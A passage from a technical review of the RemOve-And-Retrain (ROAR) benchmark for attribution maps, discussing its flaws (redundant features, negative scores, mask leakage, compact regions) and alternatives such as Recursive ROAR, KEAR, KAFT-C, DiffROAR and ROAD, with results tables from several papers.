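That reassurance is too strong. The three-feature example above is a linear model, and ROAR still gives the wrong ranking the better score. The best model in that example gives $x_2$ no weight, but the result is the same if $x_2$ is $1.1z + \eta$ instead of $z + \eta$, in which case all three features contribute. The result depends on whether the retrained model can use other features in place of the removed ones, and photographs contain many pixels that can serve as substitutes.

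### What the reviewers asked

A reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, raised a more basic question about what ROAR measures. Attribution maps are supposed to explain how an existing network makes its decisions, but ROAR measures the accuracy of newly trained networks.

The reviewer illustrated the problem using a version of MNIST with a decoy patch in the corner of each image. Suppose a network has learned to use only the patch. A faithful map highlights the corner and ignores the digit. When ROAR deletes the corner and retrains, the new network learns to use the digit instead, and accuracy hardly falls. A map that highlights both the corner and the digit would get a better result, although the digit played no part in the original network's decisions. ROAR would thus penalize a method for correctly exposing a biased model, which is one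 of the main reasons for using attribution maps.

Two reviewers wanted the tests to include coarse methods such as Grad-CAM. The best-scoring methods seemed to remove entire objects, and a map of 14 by 14 cells would do the same even if its details were wrong. One reviewer worried that ROAR might be biased toward a certain style of map and suggested making all maps equally coarse before removing pixels.

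The same reviewer mainly complained that ROAR barely distinguished between the methods, apart from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, and that the paper did not explain why. Another reviewer thought this was too much to ask of a single test. The complaint is partly unfair, since a benchmark can't separate methods that are equally poor. But Hooker and colleagues had no independent evidence that the methods were equally poor, and the keep-and-retrain results suggest they weren't.

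A reviewer suggested training two networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights and checking whether a method ranks the same pixels highest in both. This would have taken little computation compared with the rest of the study. If the rankings differ, the maps may be noisy, or the two networks may really use different pixels. The second possibility is a further problem for ROAR, because one network's ranking might not apply to the next network trained on the same data.

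### Images in 2026

The amount of computation ROAR requires has limited its use. The published results required training 2,100 networks, five for each combination of 14 rankings, three image collections and ten settings. Sarpong and Commey observe that most uses of the test have been small in scale, but they still count it among the more defensible measures of faithfulness because it controls for how unusual the damaged images are.

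*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes the path of Integrated Gradients so that large structures are added first and fine detail later, rather than brightening the whole picture evenly from black. This makes the maps less speckled. The paper compares the method with others on ImageNet and on photographs of pets and flowers, but reports ROAR results only for the small pictures of CIFAR-10. With half the pixels removed, the retrained network's accuracy was about 30 percent, lower than for any competing method.

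The result supports the method, but the method's smoother maps may also produce more compact deleted regions, which may help under ROAR for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Kim and colleagues recognized a related problem in tests without retraining, where the shape of the deleted region can itself reveal information. They therefore added ROAD, a test that needs no retraining and fills each deleted pixel with a noisy blend of its surroundings. Their method also had the best overall ROAD score on all three networks they tried. *H-Sets* (2026), which scores groups of interacting pixels, used ROAD instead of ROAR because of the computation retraining requires.

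Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026), in *Seeing Why*, found a case in which ROAR fails completely. They simulated an optical classifier, which sorts small color photographs into ten classes by passing light through patterned plates. Because of its design, each class's probability, measured against a fixed reference level, can be divided exactly among the parts of the encoded picture. They ranked the pixels by their evidence for the true class, deleted the top ones and retrained. The first four columns of numbers show percent accuracy after retraining, compared with 72.3 percent on intact pictures. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could identify the class from the removal mask alone.

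| Ranking | 10% removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | Class from mask alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the true class | 66.2 | 68.9 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 90–98 |
| Strength of the encoded pixel (ignores the model) | 65.7 | 59.2 | 55.2 | 48.1 | 28–35 |
| Random scores | 71.7 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 10–11 |

By the usual reading, the evidence map is worse than random from 30 percent onward, and accuracy rises as more of its top pixels are removed. The last column shows why. The choice of which pixels to delete depended partly on the true label, so the deleted pixels form a different pattern for each class, and the retrained network can identify the class from that pattern. Tongloy and Jomtarak conclude that ROAR can't rank maps of this kind.

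Without retraining, deleting the 5 percent of pixels ranked highest by the same evidence map cut accuracy from 73.0 to 8.7 percent, while random deletion left it at 70.6 percent. Tongloy and Jomtarak acknowledge that this test is biased, because it deletes pixels by setting their contrast to zero, which is also the reference value for the evidence scores. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and it shows how completely a leak through the mask can hide such a difference in the retraining test.

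### Tables in 2026

Retraining takes much less computation for tabular data. Katakam (2026) ran 200 rounds of retraining for *AGOP-IxG* in about seven hours on a single GPU. The datasets were Adult Income, with 104 features for predicting whether a person's income is high, and Credit Card Default, with 23 features for predicting whether a customer will miss a payment.

Katakam compared five methods: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SHAP (which estimates a feature's average effect across combinations of the other features), LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input) and the new method AGOP-IxG, a version of gradient times input that filters out directions in which the model's gradients rarely point. Katakam scored each method by the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of features removed, from 0 to 50 percent, where lower is better. The areas ranged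 from 0.3940 to 0.4005 on the income data and from 0.3743 to 0.3834 on the credit data. Katakam concludes that the five methods identify comparably important features.

The data support a weaker conclusion. Dividing each area by the width of the interval, 0.5, gives an average accuracy between 78.8 and 80.1 percent on the income data, compared with 81.5 percent for the intact table. Deleting up to half of the features lowered accuracy by less than three points on average, so the methods had little room to differ. With four of the five methods, accuracy even rose slightly at first, to about 82 percent. Katakam suggests that the retrained network relied on correlated features instead. The 200 rounds did not include a random ranking, so the results can't show whether any of the methods did better than chance.

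The results on the credit data are even less informative, because accuracy is a poor measure of lost information when the original model does no better than a constant guess. The intact network was 77.4 percent accurate, but about 78 percent of the customers did not default, so always predicting "no default" would be slightly more accurate.

Katakam also changed the procedure by averaging the scores over all training examples and deleting the same columns from every row. This tests a method's overall ranking of features rather than its explanations of individual predictions. AGOP-IxG came last on the income data, although it had the highest rank correlation with the known answers on three artificial datasets, where Katakam could check each explanation separately. The change does remove the problem Tongloy and Jomtarak encountered, because a mask that is the same for every row can't reveal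 any row's label.

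## Informative features that ROAR leaves in place

ROAR rates a map as worse if the network stays accurate after being retrained without the features the map ranked highest. But the retrained network will stay accurate whenever the remaining features still identify the label, even if the map correctly showed what the original network used.

Mutual information makes the problem precise. It measures by how many bits, on average, learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

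$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where $H$ is the entropy. With two equally common classes, images that settle their labels carry 1 bit of information about them, and blank images carry none. More information generally allows higher accuracy, so Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, treat the retrained network's accuracy as a stand-in for the mutual information between the altered images and their labels. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, use the same idea to state what ROAR assumes. If $T$ is the set of features that a good method ranks highest, then after their deletion

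$$I(X_{\text{without } T};\, Y) \approx 0$$

This condition does not involve the model. Song and colleagues show the consequence with an input of two random bits, where the label equals the first bit. Suppose that half of all models rely on the first bit and half on the second, and that one map always identifies the bit its model relies on. A fixed map that ranks the first bit highest for every model contains no information about the model, but it gets a better ROAR score because deleting the first bit always removes the information needed to predict the label.

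### Duplicate features

The assumption fails for a faithful map if the network used one feature and ignored a duplicate of it. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example of the film review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A classifier may rely on "great" alone. If ROAR masks that word, the retrained classifier can use "liked" and stay just as accurate.

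Hooker and colleagues had suggested computing new scores after each round of retraining but found it too expensive for their experiments. Madsen and colleagues carried it out on text and called it Recursive ROAR:

1. Score the words of every text with the current network, and replace the top tenth with a neutral mask symbol.
2. Train a new network on the masked texts.
3. Score the words again with the new network, mask another tenth, and repeat until nothing is left.

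In the example, "liked" moves to the top of the ranking in the second round and is removed too. The procedure also helps with the decoy patch that a NeurIPS reviewer described. After the first round deletes the patch, the new network relies on the digit, a faithful method highlights the digit, and accuracy falls in later rounds.

Madsen and colleagues checked the procedure on Hooker and colleagues' artificial data with 16 features, using the weights of a linear model as scores. Recursive ROAR produced the same accuracy curve as the correct ranking, while ordinary ROAR did worse. They then tested eight text datasets with two kinds of network: an LSTM, which reads a text word by word, and RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. To summarize each curve, they compared the performance $p(r)$ after masking a share $r$ of the words by score with the performance $b(r)$ after masking the same share at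 random:

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}$$

A method scores 0 if it is no better than random, and 100 percent if masking the few words it ranks highest lowers the model's performance as much as masking the whole text. The table gives the scores, in percent, for five of the datasets. "Attention" refers to the weights the LSTM itself uses to combine the words.

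| Task | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
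| Artificial reasoning puzzles (bAbI-3) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method was best for every task and model. Integrated Gradients did well on film reviews. On SNLI, it did worse than random with the LSTM but came first with RoBERTa. It needed 50 gradients per text, while the plain gradient needed one. Redundancy mattered most for the hospital records, which average over 2,000 words. On these records, the gradient did better than random only after Madsen and colleagues recomputed the scores.

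Masking a tenth of a long text at once can still leave duplicates behind. Madsen and colleagues masked tokens (words or parts of words) in the hospital records one at a time, and masking ten chosen by Integrated Gradients lowered RoBERTa's performance to 55 percent. Masking about 51 tokens in one step lowered it only to 65 percent.

The recursive version is a better test of a method, but it tests individual maps less directly because the scores after the first round come from new networks. A good result therefore describes how the method works for an architecture and a task, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge.

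Recomputing the scores doesn't solve every problem with related features either. In the earlier three-feature example, the best model was $x_1 - x_3$, which uses $x_3$ only to cancel shared noise. If the test deletes $x_3$ first, the new best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which again relies equally on both features. Deleting $x_2$ next leaves $x_1$, which still predicts 85 percent of the labels correctly. Deleting $x_1$ and $x_2$ instead would have left only noise.

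### Features with negative scores

Cai and colleagues point to a second kind of leftover information, in features with large negative scores. ROAR removes these features last because it deletes the highest scores first. A negative score means that a feature counts against the predicted class, usually because it is evidence for another class, so the feature can be very informative about the label.

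Suppose that a dataset has 100 dogs and 100 cats, and that 80 of the dogs and 60 of the cats wear a collar. A collar is weak evidence for "dog", so it gets a positive score in pictures of dogs and a negative score in pictures of cats. Highest-first deletion therefore removes the collars from the dogs and leaves them on the cats:

| | Dogs with collar | Dogs without | Cats with collar | Cats without |
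|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| After deletion | 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Before deletion, someone who looked only for a collar could label 60 percent of the pictures correctly. After deletion, only cats have collars, and the same person could label 80 percent correctly. The mutual information between collar and label rises from 0.03 to 0.40 bits. Deletion has made the collar more informative, even though every score had the right sign.

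Madsen and colleagues describe the same effect in text. If the word "and" counts slightly toward a positive review, masking it only in positive reviews means that every remaining "and" identifies a negative one. They argue that this can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

Cai and colleagues' first theorem generalizes the point to many classes. They call a feature secondary evidence for class $y$ if it is informative about $y$, but less informative than the main features of $y$, and more informative about some other class $y^*$. They prove that highest-first deletion increases the mutual information between this feature and $y$. They assume, as in the collar example, that deletion removes the feature from every image of $y^*$ and from no image of $y$.

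The theorem is too general as stated, because its proof uses an approximation that is accurate only if the deleted occurrences are a small share of all images. For example, suppose there are three equally common classes, and every dog, a tenth of the cats and none of the birds wear a collar. Removing the dogs' collars lowers the information that a collar carries about "cat" from 0.13 to 0.05 bits, because a collar had been strong evidence against "cat".

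The conclusion always holds if the share of images containing the feature is at least as high in class $y$ as among all other images. The mutual information is a convex function of the share among the other images and is zero when the two shares are equal, so it can only rise as deletion lowers that share to zero. With hundreds of classes, a feature found in only two of them will usually meet this condition, so the theorem is a reasonable guide for ImageNet.

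The second theorem explains why part of the object itself can get a negative score. A feature may raise the raw score of the correct class and still lower its probability, if it raises the scores of rival classes more. Let $\xi_k$ be the amount that the feature adds to the raw score of class $k$. The condition is

$$1 < e^{\xi_y} < \mathbb{E}_{k \neq y}\big[e^{\xi_k}\big]$$

where the average weights each rival class by the probability that the model gives it without the feature. Suppose that "cat" and "dog" both start with a raw score of 0, and that a furry ear adds 1 to "cat" and 2 to "dog". The probability of "cat" falls from 50 to 27 percent. A faithful map of the probability must therefore give the cat's ear a negative score, and ROAR will leave the ear in the picture.

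### Keeping features and retraining less

The simplest fix is to delete the features with the largest absolute scores first, which Cai and colleagues write as |ROAR|. Hooker and colleagues had in effect tried this when they squared the scores. Ranking by absolute score solves the problem with negative scores but not the problem with duplicate features.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-scored features and delete the rest. This is Hooker and colleagues' keep-and-retrain test, which they rename KEAR. It asks only whether the highest-scored features are informative, so duplicates elsewhere in the image no longer count against a map. They also propose two cheaper versions:

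- KAFT ("keep and fine-tune") starts from the original network and trains it a little further on a fifth of the altered training images.
- KAFT-C does the same with a tenth of the images and changes only the last layer. The frozen lower layers can't learn to use features that the original network ignored, which ties the result more closely to that network.

Cai and colleagues calculate that KAFT-C is 100 times faster than KEAR when it uses a tenth of the images and a tenth of the training epochs (passes through the data). The same calculation with the settings in their experiments gives a speedup of about 30 times for MNIST, 80 for CIFAR-10 and 300 for STL10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. KAFT-C also needs attribution maps for far fewer training images.

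The table shows percent accuracy with 90% of the pixels deleted. Lower accuracy is better for ROAR, and higher is better for the other two tests.

| Test and dataset | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR, MNIST | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| ROAR, CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| ROAR, STL10 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| KEAR, MNIST | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
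| KEAR, CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| KEAR, STL10 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
| KAFT-C, MNIST | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| KAFT-C, CIFAR-10 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
| KAFT-C, STL10 | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |

Under ROAR, Integrated Gradients never beats random deletion. It comes first every time under the other two tests, although under KEAR on CIFAR-10 its lead over SmoothGrad is smaller than the variation between runs. The MNIST maps show how pixels with negative scores preserve information. In one image of a 7, these pixels form a 1, and in one image of a 9 they form a 4. A retrained network can learn to classify the remaining 1 shape as a 7.

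*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had found the same resistance to deletion in a separate ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10. When Integrated Gradients was used to rank the pixels, the retrained network lost no accuracy until 70 percent of them had been removed.

Cai and colleagues also ran a test called |RAFT-C|, which deletes the pixels with the largest absolute scores and retrains only the last layer. Integrated Gradients reduced accuracy on MNIST to 11.35 percent, the lowest of the three methods. That is exactly the share of 1s among the MNIST test digits, so the network was probably guessing "1" for blank images. With a black reference input, all background pixels score zero. Because most of the image is background, deleting the top-scoring 90 percent of pixels removes every stroke. Scores made by multiplying the image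 by random numbers would do the same. On CIFAR-10, where this shortcut is not available, Integrated Gradients reduced accuracy to 19.7 percent, no better than random deletion (19.1 percent).

### Integrated Gradients on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Cai and colleagues used KAFT-C on two pretrained networks, the convolutional network ResNet50 and the vision transformer SwinT. They added Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs, and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, which adds noise to the points along the path. The table shows percent accuracy with only the top tenth of the pixels left.

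| Method | ResNet50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| Gradient | 13.1 | 7.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 18.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient times input | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 24.7 | 9.9 |
| Expected Gradients | 22.1 | 19.4 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 35.6 | 42.9 |

Integrated Gradients does well on ResNet50 but only slightly better than random scores on SwinT. The ranking of methods also depends on the fraction of pixels removed. With half the pixels left, SmoothGrad does worse than random scores on both networks, and Integrated Gradients does better than SmoothGrad on SwinT.

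Cai and colleagues suggest two causes for the collapse. The function may be nearly flat along most of the path from the reference input to the image, so that the average gradient barely reflects the steep part. The effects of interacting features may also cancel along a straight path. For example, $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ depends on both features, but they are equal everywhere on the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so the gradient there is zero and Integrated Gradients gives both a score of zero. Noise moves the points off the line, which would explain why the smoothed version does so much better. Cai and colleagues didn't test either cause separately.

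### Is the argument circular?

Cai and colleagues chose the three methods in their smaller experiments as a reference for quality. On theoretical grounds, they expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad to beat the gradient, and they count the match between this order and the results in favor of KEAR and KAFT-C. But a test should be used to determine whether Integrated Gradients is more faithful. Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the change in output, but complete scores can still miss both features that matter, as the example with $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ shows.

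They also treat the two surprising results inconsistently. They looked for a fault in the test when ROAR ranked Integrated Gradients low, but in the method when KAFT-C ranked it low on SwinT. They also replace deleted pixels with values from the reference input of Integrated Gradients. They argue that scores and deletions should share one definition of absence, but this choice favors methods that use a reference input over the gradient and SmoothGrad, which have none.

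The argument about signs still holds despite these objections, because the collar example doesn't depend on Integrated Gradients or any other method. The collapse on SwinT also shows that KAFT-C doesn't automatically favor Integrated Gradients. But the evidence doesn't show that a method that does better under KAFT-C is more faithful. Showing this would require models whose important features are known in advance.

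### The dispute over keep-and-retrain

Hooker and colleagues called keep-and-retrain "a poor discriminator between estimators". Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison with ROAR was unfair. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad produce unsigned scores, so their ROAR results are actually |ROAR| results. Including them alongside methods with signed scores, which suffer from the sign problem, widens the range of ROAR results.

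Hooker and colleagues' data for the Birdsnap bird photographs largely support this. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst methods.

| Methods compared | Keep the top 10% | Delete the top 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Six with signed scores | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| All twelve | 17.6 | 59.8 |

ROAR separates methods with signed scores from each other only slightly better than keep-and-retrain does, and keep-and-retrain also separates some of them clearly from chance. Keeping the top tenth of pixels by Integrated Gradients gave 62.64 percent accuracy, close to the 66.65 percent for intact pictures, while keeping a random tenth gave 37.24 percent. As on ImageNet, the lowest-scored tenth was also informative. It gave 60.30 percent, though the pattern of deleted pixels may have revealed part of the label.

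But signs can't account for most of the gap between the methods. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring alone made single maps only slightly better than random scores under ROAR, and far worse than SmoothGrad-Squared.

### Comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, had already combined the two tests. Their measure, DiffROAR, trains one network on only the top-scored share $k$ of the pixels and another on only the lowest-scored share $k$, and subtracts the accuracies:

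$$\text{DiffROAR}(E, k) = A_{\text{top } k}(E) - A_{\text{bottom } k}(E)$$

Random scores give zero on average. A negative value means that the lowest-ranked pixels are more useful than the highest-ranked ones. Duplicates still limit the measure, because even a perfect map gets zero if every pixel carries the same information.

Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute size of the gradient, which avoids the sign problem. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered slightly to mislead them.

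| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), fully connected | Positive | Positive, and much larger |
| Fashion MNIST, fully connected | About zero for most $k$ | Positive |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |
| Ten groups of ImageNet classes, ResNet18 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |

For ordinary ResNets, the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest. Taking absolute values did not fix this, and on an ordinary ResNet18, signed scores did better than absolute ones for $k$ below 50 percent. The results for adversarially trained networks improved further as the training allowed larger changes to the input. The same attribution method can therefore do well or badly depending on how the network was trained.

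DiffROAR assumes that retrained networks use the same features as the original one, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the informative features are known. Each image stacks two blocks in random order, a handwritten 0 or 1 that determines the label and a square pattern that is the same in every image. Ordinary networks reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blanking the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Their gradient maps still highlighted both blocks, while maps from adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

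Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image shows where the digit can appear in other images. When they always put the digit on top, the ordinary networks' maps highlighted only the digit. They also proved a version of the result for a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer. If the signal can appear in any of several positions, the training problem has a solution whose gradient is equally large at all of them, wherever the signal is in a given image. Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and an occlusion method also highlighted the empty block on BlockMNIST.

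The gradient arguably measures sensitivity correctly here. Drawing part of a digit over the square pattern could change the class score, so the score is sensitive to those pixels. But it is a mistake to interpret a large gradient as evidence that the network used what those pixels currently show. Shah and colleagues make much the same point, saying that the result seems natural in hindsight but that someone looking at the map would conclude that the square pattern had influenced the prediction.

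## What the shape of the removed region does to the score

The shape of the removal mask, the pattern of deleted pixels, affects the retrained network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to the attribution's faithfulness. If the deleted pixels trace a recognizable outline, the network can learn the class from that outline and stay accurate. Deleting one large connected region destroys far more information than deleting the same number of scattered pixels, so accuracy falls sharply.

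### Learning the class from the holes

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the first effect with a network that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right side of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR replaces the object with a gray patch. The retrained network learns that a patch on the left means "left". Its accuracy hardly falls, so the map gets a very poor score even though it highlights exactly the right pixels.

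They call this class information leakage and analyze it with mutual information. Let $x'$ be the altered image, $C$ its class and $M$ the removal mask. Then

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

The outcome limits how accurate a retrained network can be. With half a bit of information about two equally common classes, the best possible classifier is between 75 and 89 percent accurate. Feature information is what the remaining pixel values add about the class once the mask is known, and mask information is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The mitigator is what the mask would still add once the altered image has been seen, so it is large only if the mask is hard to infer from that image.

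In the left-or-right task, suppose that both sides are equally common and that the map always covers the whole object. The terms, in bits, are then:

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Perfect continuation of the background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mask alone is enough to identify the class in both cases. If the removed region is filled with gray, a network can find it by its color and use all the class information that the mask leaks. If the fill is undetectable, the altered image no longer reveals where the object was.

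Feature information is not quite the right quantity for a test to measure, though Rong and colleagues treat it as such. Suppose that a map always ranks the top left pixel first for one class and the top right pixel first for the other. Deleting that one pixel leaves the picture practically intact, but the feature information is zero because the mask already reveals the class. Their practical advice to hide the mask doesn't depend on which quantity a test should measure.

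They measured the leak on CIFAR-10 with eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, and the SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions of each. They trained a ResNet-18 on the removal masks alone. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 85 percent for a network trained on the full images. A second, very small network learned to tell mean-colored holes from original pixels almost without error, so the mitigator was close to zero. The leak in Tongloy and Jomtarak's optical classifier was therefore an extreme case of a common problem.

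A leak raises accuracy whichever pixels the test deletes. Higher accuracy worsens an attribution method's score under ROAR and improves it under keep-and-retrain. Among the four versions of Integrated Gradients, the SmoothGrad version came last under ROAR and first under keep-and-retrain. Across all eight methods, the two tests' rankings had a correlation of −0.01. Leaks may also explain why keep-and-retrain nearly reversed ROAR's ranking in Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. Because of the leak, even a meaningless map can get a perfect keep-and-retrain score if it leads the test to delete pixels from the top of the picture for one class and from the bottom for the other.

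### Hiding the holes

ROAD, short for "Remove and Debias", replaces the mean color with a fill that is harder to notice. It assumes that each removed pixel is a weighted mean of its eight neighbors, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbors and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Some of those neighbors may be missing too, so ROAD solves the equations for all missing pixels together. For example, in a single row where each missing pixel is the mean of its two neighbors, two missing pixels between the values 3 and 9 would become 5 and 7. ROAD then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to spot pixels that are exact averages of their surroundings.

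Rong and colleagues found that this fill also made retraining largely unnecessary for ranking attribution methods, so ROAD tests the original network directly. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903, consistent with the time saving of "up to 99%" they report. The table shows the rank correlations between versions of the test on CIFAR-10.

| Rankings compared | Mean color | ROAD's fill |
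|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored first against lowest-scored first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-scored first against lowest-scored first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, highest-scored first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, lowest-scored first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The rankings agree much better under the new fill, but the accuracies used to compute them still differ. The next table gives percent accuracy after deleting the pixels that the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients scored highest.

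| Fill and training | 10% removed | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean color, retrained (ROAR) | 74.9 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 65.2 |
| ROAD's fill, retrained | 69.7 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 60.4 |
| Mean color, not retrained | 44.1 | 22.0 | 14.7 | 10.9 |
| ROAD's fill, not retrained (ROAD) | 67.7 | 54.1 | 45.6 | 24.6 |

Under ROAR, accuracy stays at about 75 percent whether 10 or 50 percent of the pixels are missing, as expected if the network relies on the shape of the holes. ROAD's fill lowers this accuracy. But with half the pixels removed, retraining still adds 22 points, so the filled images still differ from those the original network was trained on. Skipping the retraining is safe only if this difference affects all attribution methods about equally, which seems roughly true on CIFAR-10.

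Results were weaker on Food-101, which has larger photographs. The rankings with and without retraining still agreed well, with a correlation of 0.81 in both removal orders. With retraining, the new fill raised the agreement between removal orders from −0.26 to 0.26. Without retraining, which is how ROAD normally works, that agreement fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues point out that the accuracy curves were often very close, so small differences could change the ranking.

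Users of ROAD should therefore check both orders. *H-Sets* reports only one, stating that both give the same results, but the original experiments do not support this. The two orders did produce exactly the same ranking when *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) applied ROAD to nine methods on satellite images of burn scars. That paper describes ROAD as reducing some artifacts of deletion, not eliminating every shift in the data.

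Rong and colleagues filled the holes with a more powerful image generator and found that this fill was the hardest to detect. But the generator needed training and tuning, added new markings to a dog in one image, and produced its own artifacts when most of the picture was missing.

### Scattered pixels and a single rectangle

Even a perfectly hidden mask affects the score by how much information it destroys. In a 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues compared two ways of deleting pixels from CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. One deleted random pixels, and the other deleted a single, randomly placed rectangle of the same area. They retrained a ResNet50 each time. The table shows percent accuracy.

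| Deleted region | 10% removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One random rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

Neither the scattered pattern nor the rectangle depends on the network, so neither explains anything about it. But ROAR would give the rectangle a far better score at every removal fraction, because scattered deletion leaves redundant neighboring pixels in place, while a rectangle covering 90 percent of the picture leaves only a narrow margin.

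Hooker and colleagues' random control deletes scattered pixels, so a method whose top-scored pixels form compact regions can score much better than the control without finding anything the network used. A fairer control would delete random regions as compact as the method's own.

### Blurring a map improves its score

Song and colleagues next blurred real attribution maps before using them to choose pixels. Their argument rests on the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let $Z$ stand for the network and the attribution method, $A$ for the map and $\tilde{A}$ for the blurred map. The blur uses only the map, so for any given image $X$

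$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \leq I(Z; A \mid X)$$

If blurring nevertheless improves the ROAR score, the better score can't mean that the map contains more information about the network.

They prove that this can happen with their earlier example of two random bits, in which the first bit is the label and half the models rely on each bit. Treat the bits as pixels, and let the map $A$ be $(2, 1)$ if the model relies on the first pixel and $(1, 2)$ if it relies on the second. Now process the map by the rule

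$$\tilde{A} = (A_1 + A_2,\; A_1 + A_2 - \varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The two scores always add up to 3, so every processed map is $(3, 3 - \varepsilon)$ and contains no information about the model. The test then deletes the higher-scored pixel:

| Map | Model relies on first pixel | Model relies on second pixel | Average accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
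| Original | First pixel deleted, 50% | Second pixel deleted, 100% | 75% |
| Processed | First pixel deleted, 50% | First pixel deleted, 50% | 50% |

The example shows only that such an improvement is possible. Subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the first score instead of the second would always delete the useless pixel and raise accuracy to 100 percent.

Song and colleagues therefore tested two simple filters on CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and CUB-200. The Gaussian filter averages each score with the scores around it, and the maximum filter replaces each score with the highest one in a 3-by-3 pixel window. They applied both to nine kinds of maps, including controls that ignore the model, and removed 10, 30 or 50 percent of the pixels. The table shows how often filtering lowered accuracy, which counts as an improvement.

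| Test | Gaussian filter | Maximum filter |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

These counts show the direction of the effect but not its size, and some of the differences were small. The effect was strongest on CUB-200. Only Grad-CAM had inconclusive results, probably because its maps are already coarse.

The data processing inequality implies that processing a map without further access to the network cannot add information about the network, but the processing can still make the map more faithful. Reversing a map's pixel ranking loses no information, yet it turns the best ranking into the worst. A blur can discard information and still make a ranking more faithful, if it averages out noise that hid which regions mattered. Some of the 76 improvements may therefore reflect real gains in faithfulness. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of a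 bias because it does not depend on the network.

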